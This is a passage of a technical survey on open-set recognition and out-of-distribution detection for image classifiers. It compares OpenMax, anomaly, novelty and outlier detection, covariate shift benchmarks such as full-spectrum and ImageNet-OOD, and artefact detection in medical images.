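An "unknown" class may be one that nobody thought of or one that the builder deliberately left off the list. Geng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of class, borrowing their names from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". The examples below use the classifier whose labels are cat, dog and truck.

| Kind of class | What the builder has during training | Example |
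|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class | Cats |
| Known unknown | Examples marked only as negative, perhaps not sorted into classes | A pile of background pictures |
| Unknown known | No examples, but a description | Zebras, described as striped horses |
| Unknown unknown | Neither examples nor a description | Aeroplanes, if nobody thought of them |

An ordinary classifier handles only known known classes. Adding known unknown classes gives it an "other" label, and zero-shot learning uses descriptions to recognise unknown known classes. In open-set recognition, as Geng and colleagues define it, the classifier trains on known known classes and must also reject unknown unknown classes during testing.

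Whether a class is a known unknown depends on the builder's training data. Aeroplanes are a known unknown class if the background pictures include them, and an unknown unknown class if not. The label-disjoint definition does not distinguish these cases, since "aeroplane" is outside {cat, dog, truck} in both. But the difference affects what a test result means, because rejecting something that resembles a training example is easier than rejecting something entirely new.

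### OpenMax

The 1-vs-set machine was designed for linear classifiers. Bendale and Boult adapted open-set recognition to deep networks with OpenMax, which replaces softmax as the last step. It works on the logits, so the network needs no retraining.

1. For each class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. This gives a typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure how far each of those examples is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
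3. For a new input, take the classes with the highest logits and use the fitted distributions to estimate how extreme its distance from each class's average is.
4. Reduce those logits according to how extreme the distances are, and give what was taken away to a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

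The aeroplane photograph had logits of 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Suppose cat photographs average 8, 5 and −2, because cats look somewhat like dogs and nothing like trucks. The aeroplane's distance from this average is √(4 + 16 + 4), or 4.9. If nearly all training cats are within 3 of the average, this distance is extreme. Suppose OpenMax then moves 90% of the cat logit to "unknown". The logits become 0.6 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for truck and 5.4 for unknown. Softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.98, so the classifier rejects the photograph, which it had previously called a cat with a probability of 0.991.

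The main theoretical result for OpenMax is a proof that a threshold on its probability of "unknown" limits open space risk. Softmax offers no such limit, because raising the highest logit always raises the probability of that class, however far the logits move from those of any training example. Distance in the proof is between sets of logits rather than between images, so OpenMax accepts a strange picture if the network gives it the logits of a typical cat.

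Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The test set had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are mostly patterns that look meaningless to people but that the network labels confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the unmodified network. Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same logits. Half of the images the system should have rejected were fooling images, so these results don't show how much OpenMax helps with unknown classes alone.

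### Far from the data or outside the label set

Scheirer and colleagues define the problem in terms of labels, since the test data must include unknown classes, but the quantity they minimise contains only distances and training errors. The labels and distances agree if unknown classes are far from the training data and known classes are close to it, which isn't always so.

In the one-feature example, suppose that wolves, an unknown class, also measure about 5. A rule that accepts everything from 3 to 7 has an open space risk of zero but accepts every wolf. The same rule rejects an unusually large dog that measures 9. Both decisions are wrong under the label-disjoint definition.

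Bendale and Boult describe similar cases with real images. They note that an unfamiliar kind of shark may produce logits too close to those of a known shark for OpenMax to reject it on distance. This is one reason they also keep a threshold on the highest probability. Images of known classes can also fall far from their class average. OpenMax rejected a photograph that ImageNet labels "agama", a kind of lizard, because the photograph also shows a jeep. When Bendale and Boult cropped it to the lizard alone, OpenMax recognised it. They expect similar trouble with a baseball on a desk, since a network trained mainly on baseballs in play may associate it with other classes.

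Limiting open space risk therefore guarantees only that a classifier won't give known labels to most of the space far from its training data, not that it will reject unknown classes. Rejecting inputs there may be useful in itself, because the classifier has little evidence for its answer even if the true label is one it knows. But a benchmark that sorts inputs by label would count the lizard's rejection as an error, because its correct label was one of the known ones.

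### Uncertain is not unknown

*Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey by Terrance Boult and others, warns against treating uncertainty as a sign that an input is unknown. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred image of a cat even when cats are a known class, and unknown inputs "need not appear to be uncertain to a learning system". The survey concludes that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a class for everything uninteresting is enough to handle unknown inputs.

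A classifier such as an SVM can be confident about an input from a class it was not trained on. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that an SVM is least confident near its decision boundary and more confident further away. If an unknown input lies far from the boundary on the dog side, the SVM therefore labels it "dog" with more confidence than it has for most real dogs. Chow's rule would accept this input because the rule rejects only inputs for which the classifier is unsure between known classes.

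Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a neural network trained to classify handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothes. Its uncertainty was high for some digits and very low for some clothes, so no uncertainty threshold could completely separate the two groups.

*Learning and the Unknown* also concludes that existing techniques are insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks, even though some of them provably limit the risk. The limit is on how much open space a network accepts, which does not help with an unknown shark whose logits match those of a known one.

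### Is OOD detection the same problem?

The goal in both out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition is a classifier that labels known classes correctly and rejects everything else. In their survey, Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers in both fields are trying to detect semantic shift, a change in which classes appear. They also list three differences between the fields.

- **Benchmarks.** In open-set recognition, researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. In OOD detection, they take one dataset as ID and others, with no classes in common, as OOD.
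- **Extra data.** Open-set recognition discourages training on additional outliers, because it aims for a guarantee about open space. OOD detection allows it.
- **Scope.** OOD detection covers more kinds of task, such as giving one image several labels, and more kinds of method.

Open-set and OOD benchmarks can differ in where their unknown inputs come from. *OpenOOD* includes a typical open-set test that trains on six CIFAR-10 classes and treats the other four as unknown, which is the 13% case in the openness example. An OOD test might train on all ten classes and use photographs of house numbers as OOD data. Both tests satisfy the label-disjoint definition.

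Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether methods for OOD detection work for open-set recognition, and vice versa. They trained small networks in three ways and applied a range of detection scores to each. For OOD detection, they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from six other datasets. For open-set recognition, they used four tasks with held-out classes, including the one that splits CIFAR-10 into six training classes and four held-out classes. The table gives average AUROC over five runs, with the highest logit as the score.

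| Training method | OOD detection, six datasets | Open-set recognition, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ARPL+CS, from open-set recognition | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Outlier Exposure, from OOD detection | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The three training methods rank in the same order on both tasks, and Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation overall. Scores that depend on the size of the logits, such as the highest logit, did well on both. These results support the view that the two fields study the same problem.

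But some individual scores did well on only one of the tasks. On the networks trained with Outlier Exposure, the SEM score averaged 0.97 for OOD detection and 0.33 for open-set recognition, where it usually ranked unknown classes as more familiar than known ones. The reported correlation is between averages over many scores, so cases like this don't show up in it.

The networks' internal activity suggests why results on the tests can differ. Wang and colleagues found that images from held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced much the same activity as known classes in the early layers, and differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers already differed in the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and texture. A detector can therefore do well on house numbers by picking up differences between datasets, but to detect held-out classes from the same dataset it has to distinguish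 what the pictures show. The label-disjoint definition doesn't separate these two abilities.

The rule on extra training data matters too. Outlier Exposure trains the network on outliers, which makes them a known unknown class. On the small datasets, the outliers were 300,000 assorted images that closely resembled the OOD test images. Wang and colleagues then tested larger networks trained on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, with unknown classes chosen to be easy or hard to tell from the known ones. When the outliers came from a general collection of online photographs, Outlier Exposure did worse than ordinary training on all eight tests. With photographs of places, it did slightly better on the two ImageNet tests and worse on the other six. Much of its earlier success seems to have come from using outliers that happened to resemble the test images.

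Even ordinary training worked less well at this scale. With the highest logit as the score, AUROC on ImageNet was 0.80 for the easy unknown classes and 0.75 for the hard ones. These results came five years after *Learning and the Unknown* and partly support its pessimism.

In practice, OOD detection and open-set recognition now overlap considerably. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* notes that the maximum softmax probability, which began in OOD detection, is now a common baseline for open-set recognition. For an ordinary classifier with a fixed label set, it seems fair to treat the two as the same task, as long as any comparison states where the unknown classes came from and whether the detector trained on outliers.

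The usual OOD measures do not capture the guarantee that open-set recognition originally sought. In the one-feature example, where dogs lie between 4 and 6, a detector that treats larger values as more familiar has an AUROC of 1 if every OOD test input is at −3. But with its threshold at 2, its open space risk is still 0.96, and it would rate an unknown animal at 50 as more familiar than any dog.

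## How the definition differs from novelty, anomaly and outlier detection

Researchers worked on detecting unusual inputs long before the term "OOD detection" existed, calling the task novelty, anomaly or outlier detection. A novelty detector flags inputs from unseen classes, much as an OOD detector does under the label-disjoint definition. An anomaly detector may instead flag a damaged example of a familiar class, and an outlier detector flags items unlike the rest of a collection.

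### Four questions

In their survey, Yang and colleagues use four questions to tell these tasks apart.

- Should the detector catch semantic shift (new classes) or covariate shift (familiar classes in a changed form)?
- Do the normal data contain one class or several?
- Must the system also say which known class an input belongs to?
- Does the system learn from one set of data and then judge new inputs, or does it receive all the data at once?

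In OOD detection with an ordinary classifier, the system must distinguish between several known classes, and its detector should identify semantic shift. The system is trained before it judges any test inputs. The label-disjoint definition specifies only the kind of shift to detect.

### The same digits in each task

Yang and colleagues illustrate novelty detection and open-set recognition by treating the MNIST digits 0 to 5 as known and 6 to 9 as unknown. This split extends easily to the other tasks.

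| Task | What the system learns from | What it should flag | What else it should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection and open-set recognition | Images of 0 to 5, each labelled with its digit | 6 to 9 | The digit, if it is 0 to 5 |
| Novelty detection | Images of 0 to 5, with or without labels | 6 to 9 | Nothing |
| Semantic anomaly detection | Images of 0 to 5, all marked "normal" | 6 to 9 | Nothing |
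| Sensory anomaly detection | Clean images of 0 to 5, all marked "normal" | Smudged or broken images of 0 to 5 | Nothing |
| Outlier detection | The pile it has to judge, mostly 0 to 5 with a few others | The few images unlike the rest | Nothing |

The three kinds of detector treat a clean 7 and a smudged 4 differently. Under the label-disjoint definition, an OOD detector should reject the 7, because 7 is not a training label, and let the classifier label the smudged image "4". A sensory anomaly detector should flag the smudged 4, and its task assumes that the test data contains no 7s. An outlier detector may flag both images if sevens and smudges are rare in the dataset.

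Yang and colleagues regard semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection as the same problem. They use the condition P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) for semantic anomaly detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone which of these tasks a paper is about.

### Novelty detection

A novelty detector doesn't have to assign inputs to known classes, but it can still use a classifier internally if the training images have labels. It can use the classifier's maximum softmax probability as a novelty score and discard the predicted label. This doesn't work with only one known class, because softmax then always gives that class a probability of 1.

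Yang and colleagues note that users of novelty detection tend to treat novel inputs as something to learn from, whereas anomaly detection often treats them as errors or fraud. A novelty detection system that keeps finding sevens might eventually add "7" to its label set.

In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) built such a system for an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that recognises odours. The system distinguishes the odours of microbes that attack oak roots. It accepts a known label only when three classifiers agree with enough confidence. It tests how far other samples lie from the known classes in the network's internal features, and holds confirmed novelties in a quarantine buffer until there are enough to create a class.

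When Siwek and colleagues withheld classes from training, this distance had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for softmax confidence. The system created a new class in 19 of 25 simulations, and in those 19 it recognised 98.2% of fresh readings from that class. These figures may be optimistic, because the team could not ensure that training and test readings came from different cultures.

In *Learning After Model Deployment*, Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) have a person label each novel input as soon as the system detects it. The system stores an average of the features for each class. If the average z̄ comes from n examples, a new example z changes it to

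(n × z̄ + z) / (n + 1)

The class counts as well learned after a set number of updates. Until then, the system still treats examples of the class as OOD, even though it already has a label for them. Under the label-disjoint definition, by contrast, a 7 stops being OOD as soon as "7" is added to the label set, even if the system has learned little about sevens.

### Anomaly detection

In anomaly detection, someone decides what counts as normal, and all normal inputs form a single group. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, which has to flag steaks, rice and cats but should not distinguish French hotdogs from American ones. They add that builders usually restrict the inputs, for example to photographs of one product from one assembly line.

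Industrial inspection mostly looks for sensory anomalies, such as scratches and dents. To find them, the detector in *AnomalyDINO* (2024) compares small patches of an image with patches from images of good products. A bent wire in a cable produces patches with no close match. But in one type of faulty cable, two of the three wires are blue when all three should be different colors. Every patch of that image resembles some patch of a good cable, and the detector's AUROC on this fault was 0.50, no better than chance.

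*AnomalyDINO* calls the swapped wire a semantic anomaly because it breaks a rule about what a cable should contain. This use of "semantic" is broader than Yang and colleagues', which requires a new class. A classifier with the labels "cable" and "bottle" should still label the faulty cable "cable", so the faulty cable is in-distribution (ID) under the label-disjoint definition.

A defect can also be ID if it has its own label. In *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025), the known classes include defect types, and only unseen defect types or entirely new objects count as OOD. If "scratch" is one of the labels, a scratched part is ID, even though the factory would treat it as an anomaly.

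Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define anomalies without any reference to labels. They start with a distribution of normal inputs whose density at x is p⁺(x), and define the set of anomalies as

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

where the threshold τ is low enough that normal inputs rarely fall in A. Like open space risk, this can disagree with the label-disjoint definition in either direction: a 4 in very unusual handwriting may be an anomaly, while a 7 that looks just like a common way of writing 1 is not.

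The density definition necessarily counts some inputs as anomalies that the label definition does not. If we set τ so that 5% of normal digits have a density below it, those 5% are anomalies by definition, even though their labels are all in Y.

Ruff and colleagues also note that some researchers distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the normal inputs are cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed. For a classifier with the labels "cat" and "truck", only the dog is OOD, because the other two are cats. "Novelty" here therefore does not mean an unseen class.

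### Outlier detection

Outlier detection is used to find the members of a complete collection that don't fit the rest, often to clean a dataset before training. According to Yang and colleagues, the majority of the collection counts as in-distribution. Images of the digit 7 could therefore be outliers in one collection and the norm in another, whereas under the label-disjoint definition their status depends only on the label set.

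Since no one has removed the unusual items from the training data, they affect the detector's estimate of what is normal. Ruff and colleagues model such data as a mixture of normal inputs and a share η of anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri's mixture has the same form but describes the inputs the detector receives in use, not the data it learns from.

scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the guide to a widely used software library, draws the line at this point. Outlier detection starts from polluted data and novelty detection from clean data. The guide adds that outliers can't form a dense cluster, because the available methods assume that they lie where data are sparse, but novelties can.

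One method in the library, Local Outlier Factor, works in either mode. It divides the average density around an input's nearest neighbours by the density around the input, so a score near 1 suggests an ordinary input and a much higher score suggests an outlier. Suppose a pile contains thousands of images of 0 to 5 and 40 nearly identical sevens, and the method uses 20 neighbours, the number the guide suggests. All 20 neighbours of each seven are other sevens with about the same density around them, so every seven scores about 1 and is treated as ordinary.

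If the method instead learns from a clean set of digits 0 to 5 and then receives the same 40 sevens one by one, each seven's neighbours are all known digits. If the density around a seven is a quarter of the density around those neighbours, its score is 4. The detector now detects the sevens it missed before, although the formula and the images are the same. Whether the training data are clean can therefore matter more than the choice of method when looking for unknown classes.

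### Disagreement over the names

Other surveys distinguish these tasks by their training data. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) separate anomaly from novelty detection by how clean the training data are, rather than by the kind of shift. In *Analyzing rare event, anomaly, novelty and outlier detection terms*, Carreño, Inza and Lozano look at whether the training data include labelled examples of what the system should find.

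| Source | Anomaly detection | Novelty detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Finds defects or new classes, treating normal data as one group | Finds new classes |
| Salehi and colleagues | Learns from unfiltered data that may include anomalies | Learns from clean data of one class |
| scikit-learn | Covers both outlier and novelty detection | Learns from clean data |
| Carreño and colleagues | Learns from labelled normal and abnormal examples | Learns without examples of the novel class |

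Carreño and colleagues checked their scheme against the 50 most cited papers since 2000 on Google Scholar for each term. Usage matched the scheme in 28 papers on anomaly detection, 37 on novelty detection and 46 on outlier detection. In a sample of results from after 2014, the matching counts were 24, 26 and 45. They conclude that the literature supports their proposal, which seems generous for "anomaly" and "novelty", since about half of the later papers on each used the term differently.

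The term "novelty detection" has been used for different problems. One team used it for a system that learned to recognise epileptic seizures from recordings that included seizures. Another used it for a system that looked for foreign objects in packaged food but was trained only on images without any, so it had to detect something it had no examples of.

Papers disagree about which kind of shift "anomaly detection" refers to. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, use "OOD detection" for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift. For a driving system trained in cities, a kangaroo is then OOD because it belongs to an unseen class, while a car with a large bull bar is an anomalous example of a known class. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, reserve "anomaly detection" for semantic shift and want classifiers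 to cope with other changes.

Ahmed and Courville also argue that whether a change is semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is anomalous for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should label it "bed".

Many authors don't separate the terms. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats anomaly detection and OOD detection as equivalent, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "OOD" as an umbrella term for the whole group. Ruff and colleagues call anomalies, outliers and novelties all "anomalies" because they consider the methods for finding them "essentially the same".

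### When the difference matters

The differences between these fields matter less for methods. *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that collects more than 30 methods from these fields, notes that a method from one field often works in another. The choice between "semantic anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" is mostly a naming habit. The same is true of "novelty detection" and "open-set recognition" if a paper reports only how well its method separates known from unknown classes.

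Some of the names may be falling out of use. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted papers at leading venues that used models trained on both images and text. By June 2024 there were 13 on OOD detection and six on sensory anomaly detection, but two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that OOD detection has absorbed open-set recognition, and that work on semantic anomalies has stalled partly because scores on the usual one-class tests had reached about 99%.

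Those scores don't mean the problem is solved. Ahmed and Courville had already objected to tests that treat one category as normal and many very different ones as anomalies, because practical one-class systems usually look for subtle variations of the same object.

The differences in set-up still matter when comparing results. Suppose three papers each report an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting "anomalous digits". The first trains its detector on labelled examples of 6 to 9, the second tests on smudged images of 0 to 5, and the third keeps 6 to 9 out of training and tests on them. Only the third result is evidence that a detector can find inputs from unknown classes.

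## Covariate shift: should a familiar class in an unfamiliar form be rejected?

A smudged 4 is still a 4, so under the label-disjoint definition a detector should accept it and let the classifier label it. Smudging is a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change but the relation between input and label doesn't. The classifier may well be less accurate on smudged digits than on clean ones, and researchers disagree about whether it should label them.

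### Changes in inputs, label frequencies and meanings

Let P(X) describe how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) how likely each label is for a given input. If a prime marks the distribution that the classifier meets in use, covariate shift means that

P(X) ≠ P′(X), while P(Y | X) = P′(Y | X)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. It also defines label shift, in which some labels become more common and others rarer, and concept shift, in which the same inputs receive different labels.

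| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | A cat-dog classifier receives photographs taken at night |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | Cats make up 90% of the animals instead of 50% |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X) | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of "malignant" for the same scans |

Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. Suppose photographing a cat is just as likely to produce a particular blurry image as photographing a dog. The probability that the image shows a cat is then 50% if half the animals photographed are cats, and 90% if 90% of them are.

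New classes don't fit this scheme well. A photograph of a horse shows a horse whether or not a classifier was trained on horses, so when horses start to arrive, P(X) changes but the true P(Y | X) does not. This would be covariate shift by the formula alone. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) avoids this by limiting covariate shift to examples from the training classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) instead defines semantic shift as any change in P(Y | X), which would include the stricter definition of "malignant" even though it introduces no new class. Limiting covariate shift to the training classes is clearer, and the argument over rejection is about shifted inputs from those classes.

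### A dog in the fog

Suppose a classifier with the labels cat, dog and truck was trained on photographs taken in clear weather. Its detector gives an ordinary photograph a score of 0.1. Fog raises the score by 0.3, and an unknown animal raises it by 0.1.

| Photograph | True label in Y? | Correct decision under the label-disjoint definition | Score | Decision at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
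| Dog in clear weather | yes | accept | 0.1 | accept |
| Dog in fog | yes | accept | 0.4 | reject |
| Wolf in clear weather | no | reject | 0.2 | accept |
| Wolf in fog | no | reject | 0.5 | reject |

The wolf in fog combines both shifts. The detector rejects it, but only because of the fog, so it also rejects the dog in fog and accepts the wolf in clear weather.

A benchmark can hide this mistake. If all the ID photographs show dogs in clear weather and all the OOD photographs show wolves in fog, the detector's AUROC is 1. If all four combinations of animal and weather appear equally often, the AUROC is 0.75, because the wolf outranks the dog in every pairing except a wolf in clear weather with a dog in fog. If the benchmark contains only dogs in fog and wolves in clear weather, the AUROC is 0.

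Many real benchmarks resemble the first of these. *COOkeD* (2025) describes "far" OOD datasets as having both new classes and a significant covariate shift, which makes them easier to detect than "near" ones.

### The case for classifying the dog

Yang and colleagues note in their survey that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. Researchers in the neighbouring field of domain generalisation try to build classifiers that label known classes correctly in new styles and settings. A detector that rejected all such inputs would make this work useless, because nobody would see the classifier's answers.

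Zhang and colleagues add two arguments. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an altered picture of a dog unknown. Second, people normally discard or at least distrust a prediction when the detector flags the input, so flagging a picture of a dog in fog may lead them to reject a correct answer.

*COOkeD* likewise treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID "since the classifier should be able to classify them". That "should" states an aim, which is a good reason to train better classifiers but doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the one already in use.

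Tamang and colleagues want a model that generalises to known classes in new forms and rejects unknown classes. They write the total risk from OOD data as the sum of a covariate risk and a semantic risk, and aim to minimise both. One model may not be able to do this, because training that reduces one risk can increase the other. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure. Detection improved on most of the datasets with new classes, but the network became less accurate on three collections that show the CIFAR-10 classes in changed form, one of them made by corrupting CIFAR-10 pictures.

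### Full-spectrum detection

In 2022, three of the survey's authors proposed full-spectrum detection, which tests a detector on both kinds of shift. Images of known classes count as ID even if their style or quality has changed, and the detector has to separate them from images of unknown classes.

Zhang and colleagues built such a test for ImageNet-1K. Their standard test uses 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID data. The full-spectrum test adds three more sets of images from ImageNet classes:

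- 10,000 images with artificial corruptions, spread over 15 types and five levels of severity
- images in other styles, covering 200 of the classes
- a resampled set of photographs, which differs from the original because of how its makers selected them

Both tests use the same OOD images, so any change in AUROC must come from the added ID images. The table compares the maximum softmax probability with two other methods. GradNorm uses the size of a network's gradients, and SHE compares an input's features with patterns stored from the training data.

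| Method | Harder OOD datasets, standard | Harder, full-spectrum | Easier OOD datasets, standard | Easier, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GradNorm | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SHE | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

On the harder datasets, most methods lost more than ten points. Huang and Li's MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, lost the least, falling from 0.73 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are likely to flag a known class as OOD when its form changes.

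The classifier was also less accurate on the shifted images. Its accuracy was 76% on the standard ID images and 54% on the full-spectrum set. Since the full-spectrum set includes the standard images, accuracy on the shifted images alone must have been below 54%. A detector that accepted every shifted image, as the full-spectrum test requires, would therefore let through many wrong predictions. This weakens the claim that accepting these images makes a system more reliable, though it doesn't make the test a bad measure of whether a detector recognises new classes.

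Better training helps with both problems. AugMix, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, raised accuracy on the full-spectrum set to 57% and SHE's AUROC on the harder datasets from 0.61 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images lead a network to rely more on features of the class itself than on features that merely accompany it. They also tested a classifier built on DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled images. It did better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones.

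Researchers still use the full-spectrum test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applied it to several methods that modify a network's internal activations before computing a score. A version of ASH, an older method, outperformed the paper's own method.

### What detectors respond to

Performance may drop on full-spectrum tests because the shifted images are less like the training data than the unknown classes are, so any sensible detector would score them as more unusual. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky designed ImageNet-OOD to separate covariate shift from semantic shift.

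They needed images of new classes that otherwise looked like ImageNet-1K photographs, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. Both sets of photographs had therefore been gathered in the same way. After removing classes that overlapped with the known ones or were hard to tell from them, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. For covariate shift, they used existing sets of sketches, corrupted images and images in other styles, all showing ImageNet-1K classes.

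They then tested nine detection scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the scores. OpenImage-O, in the first column, also contains new classes but comes from a different source.

| Score | Ordinary ID photographs vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary ID photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
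| Highest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 |

ASH beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH did slightly worse, and none of the nine scores beat the maximum softmax probability by as much as one point. Much of the newer methods' advantage therefore seems to have come from differences between the sources of the photographs.

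In the last column, the detector should rank an ordinary photograph of an unknown class as more unusual than a sketch of a known class. All nine scores did worse than chance. ViM, which combines the logits with the network's internal features, ranked the sketch as more unusual in about 68% of pairs. The maximum softmax probability made this mistake least often, in about 54% of pairs.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether the restyled images were easier to detect only because they were farther from the training data. They used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K photograph, then compared groups of restyled images with groups of ImageNet-OOD images at similar distances. The restyled images were still easier to detect with ViM, ReAct and a third score, Energy, so distance can't fully explain the difference, at least as that network measured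 it.

One photograph of an ostrich shows the effect. The classifier recognised the ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and ViM, ReAct and Energy each rated the photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. In a zoomed-in version, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct rated the image as more familiar than only about 61% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and Energy rated it as more familiar than 84%.

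The team also ran seven of the scores on networks with random parameters. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a good detector should be unable to separate any two sets of images, and its AUROC should be about 0.5. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to rate blurred images as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy images as less unusual. Their response to blur and noise must therefore come partly from the network's structure and the formula for the score.

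Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the use of a single score. Several detectors separated the ID data (CIFAR-10) well from corrupted images, new classes and handwritten digits, but gave these OOD groups heavily overlapping scores. If a dog in fog and a wolf in clear weather both score 0.4, no threshold on that score can separate them. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, for almost any score, different input distributions can produce exactly the same score distribution.

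They think this matters because corrupted data may be best discarded, while a new class may be worth learning. Their alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. DISC adds noise to the input, removes it, and compares the result with the original in several ways and at several noise levels. It uses these comparisons to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it.

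The proof doesn't rule out using a single score under the label-disjoint definition, which requires only a decision between known and unknown classes. A score that was low for every dog, with or without fog, and high for every wolf would be enough. Jaziri and colleagues found that common scores don't behave this way, as did Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.

### The case for rejecting some familiar classes

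In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) disagree that a model should generalise to every covariate shift. They argue that some shifts make the task ill-posed, even though the labels stay the same, by hiding, distorting or removing the information the model needs. The classifier may still give a confident answer, but they say that even a correct answer would be a coincidence and nobody should rely on it.

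They are mainly concerned with medical images. Privacy rules and cost make it impractical to collect examples of everything that might appear in a scan. A hospital can tell from its records that an image came from a new scanner, but not that someone drew on the patient's skin before taking the photograph. The drawing can only be detected from the image.

Their largest experiment used photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks to label lesions malignant or benign, using 25,266 images without rulers, ink marks or colour charts (coloured patches that photographers place next to a lesion). The OOD images contained ink or charts but showed the same two kinds of lesion. Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by nine.

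Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods, with 3,795 settings in all, on these images, on chest X-rays and on photographs of metal nuts and pills. Most methods were better at detecting an artefact when its colour resembled that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking past.

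The Mahalanobis score, a common detector, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. This figure is unreliable because only 22 images had red ink alone. Hundreds of images had charts in colours similar to the lesions, and hundreds more had charts in other colours. On these, all 17 methods that use a network's internal features did worse with the dissimilar colours, but by less than five points. They also did worse when the team digitally recoloured the charts, so the cause was not some other difference between the images.

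In a cleaner test using X-rays, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray, and pasted small squares of varying brightness onto the test images. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

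They trace the effect partly to many detectors giving less weight to large deviations in features that vary a lot among the training images. Colour changes in the ink images mostly affected such features. Removing the five directions in feature space most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several methods. Varying the colours during training reduced the gap for some methods but widened it for others, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

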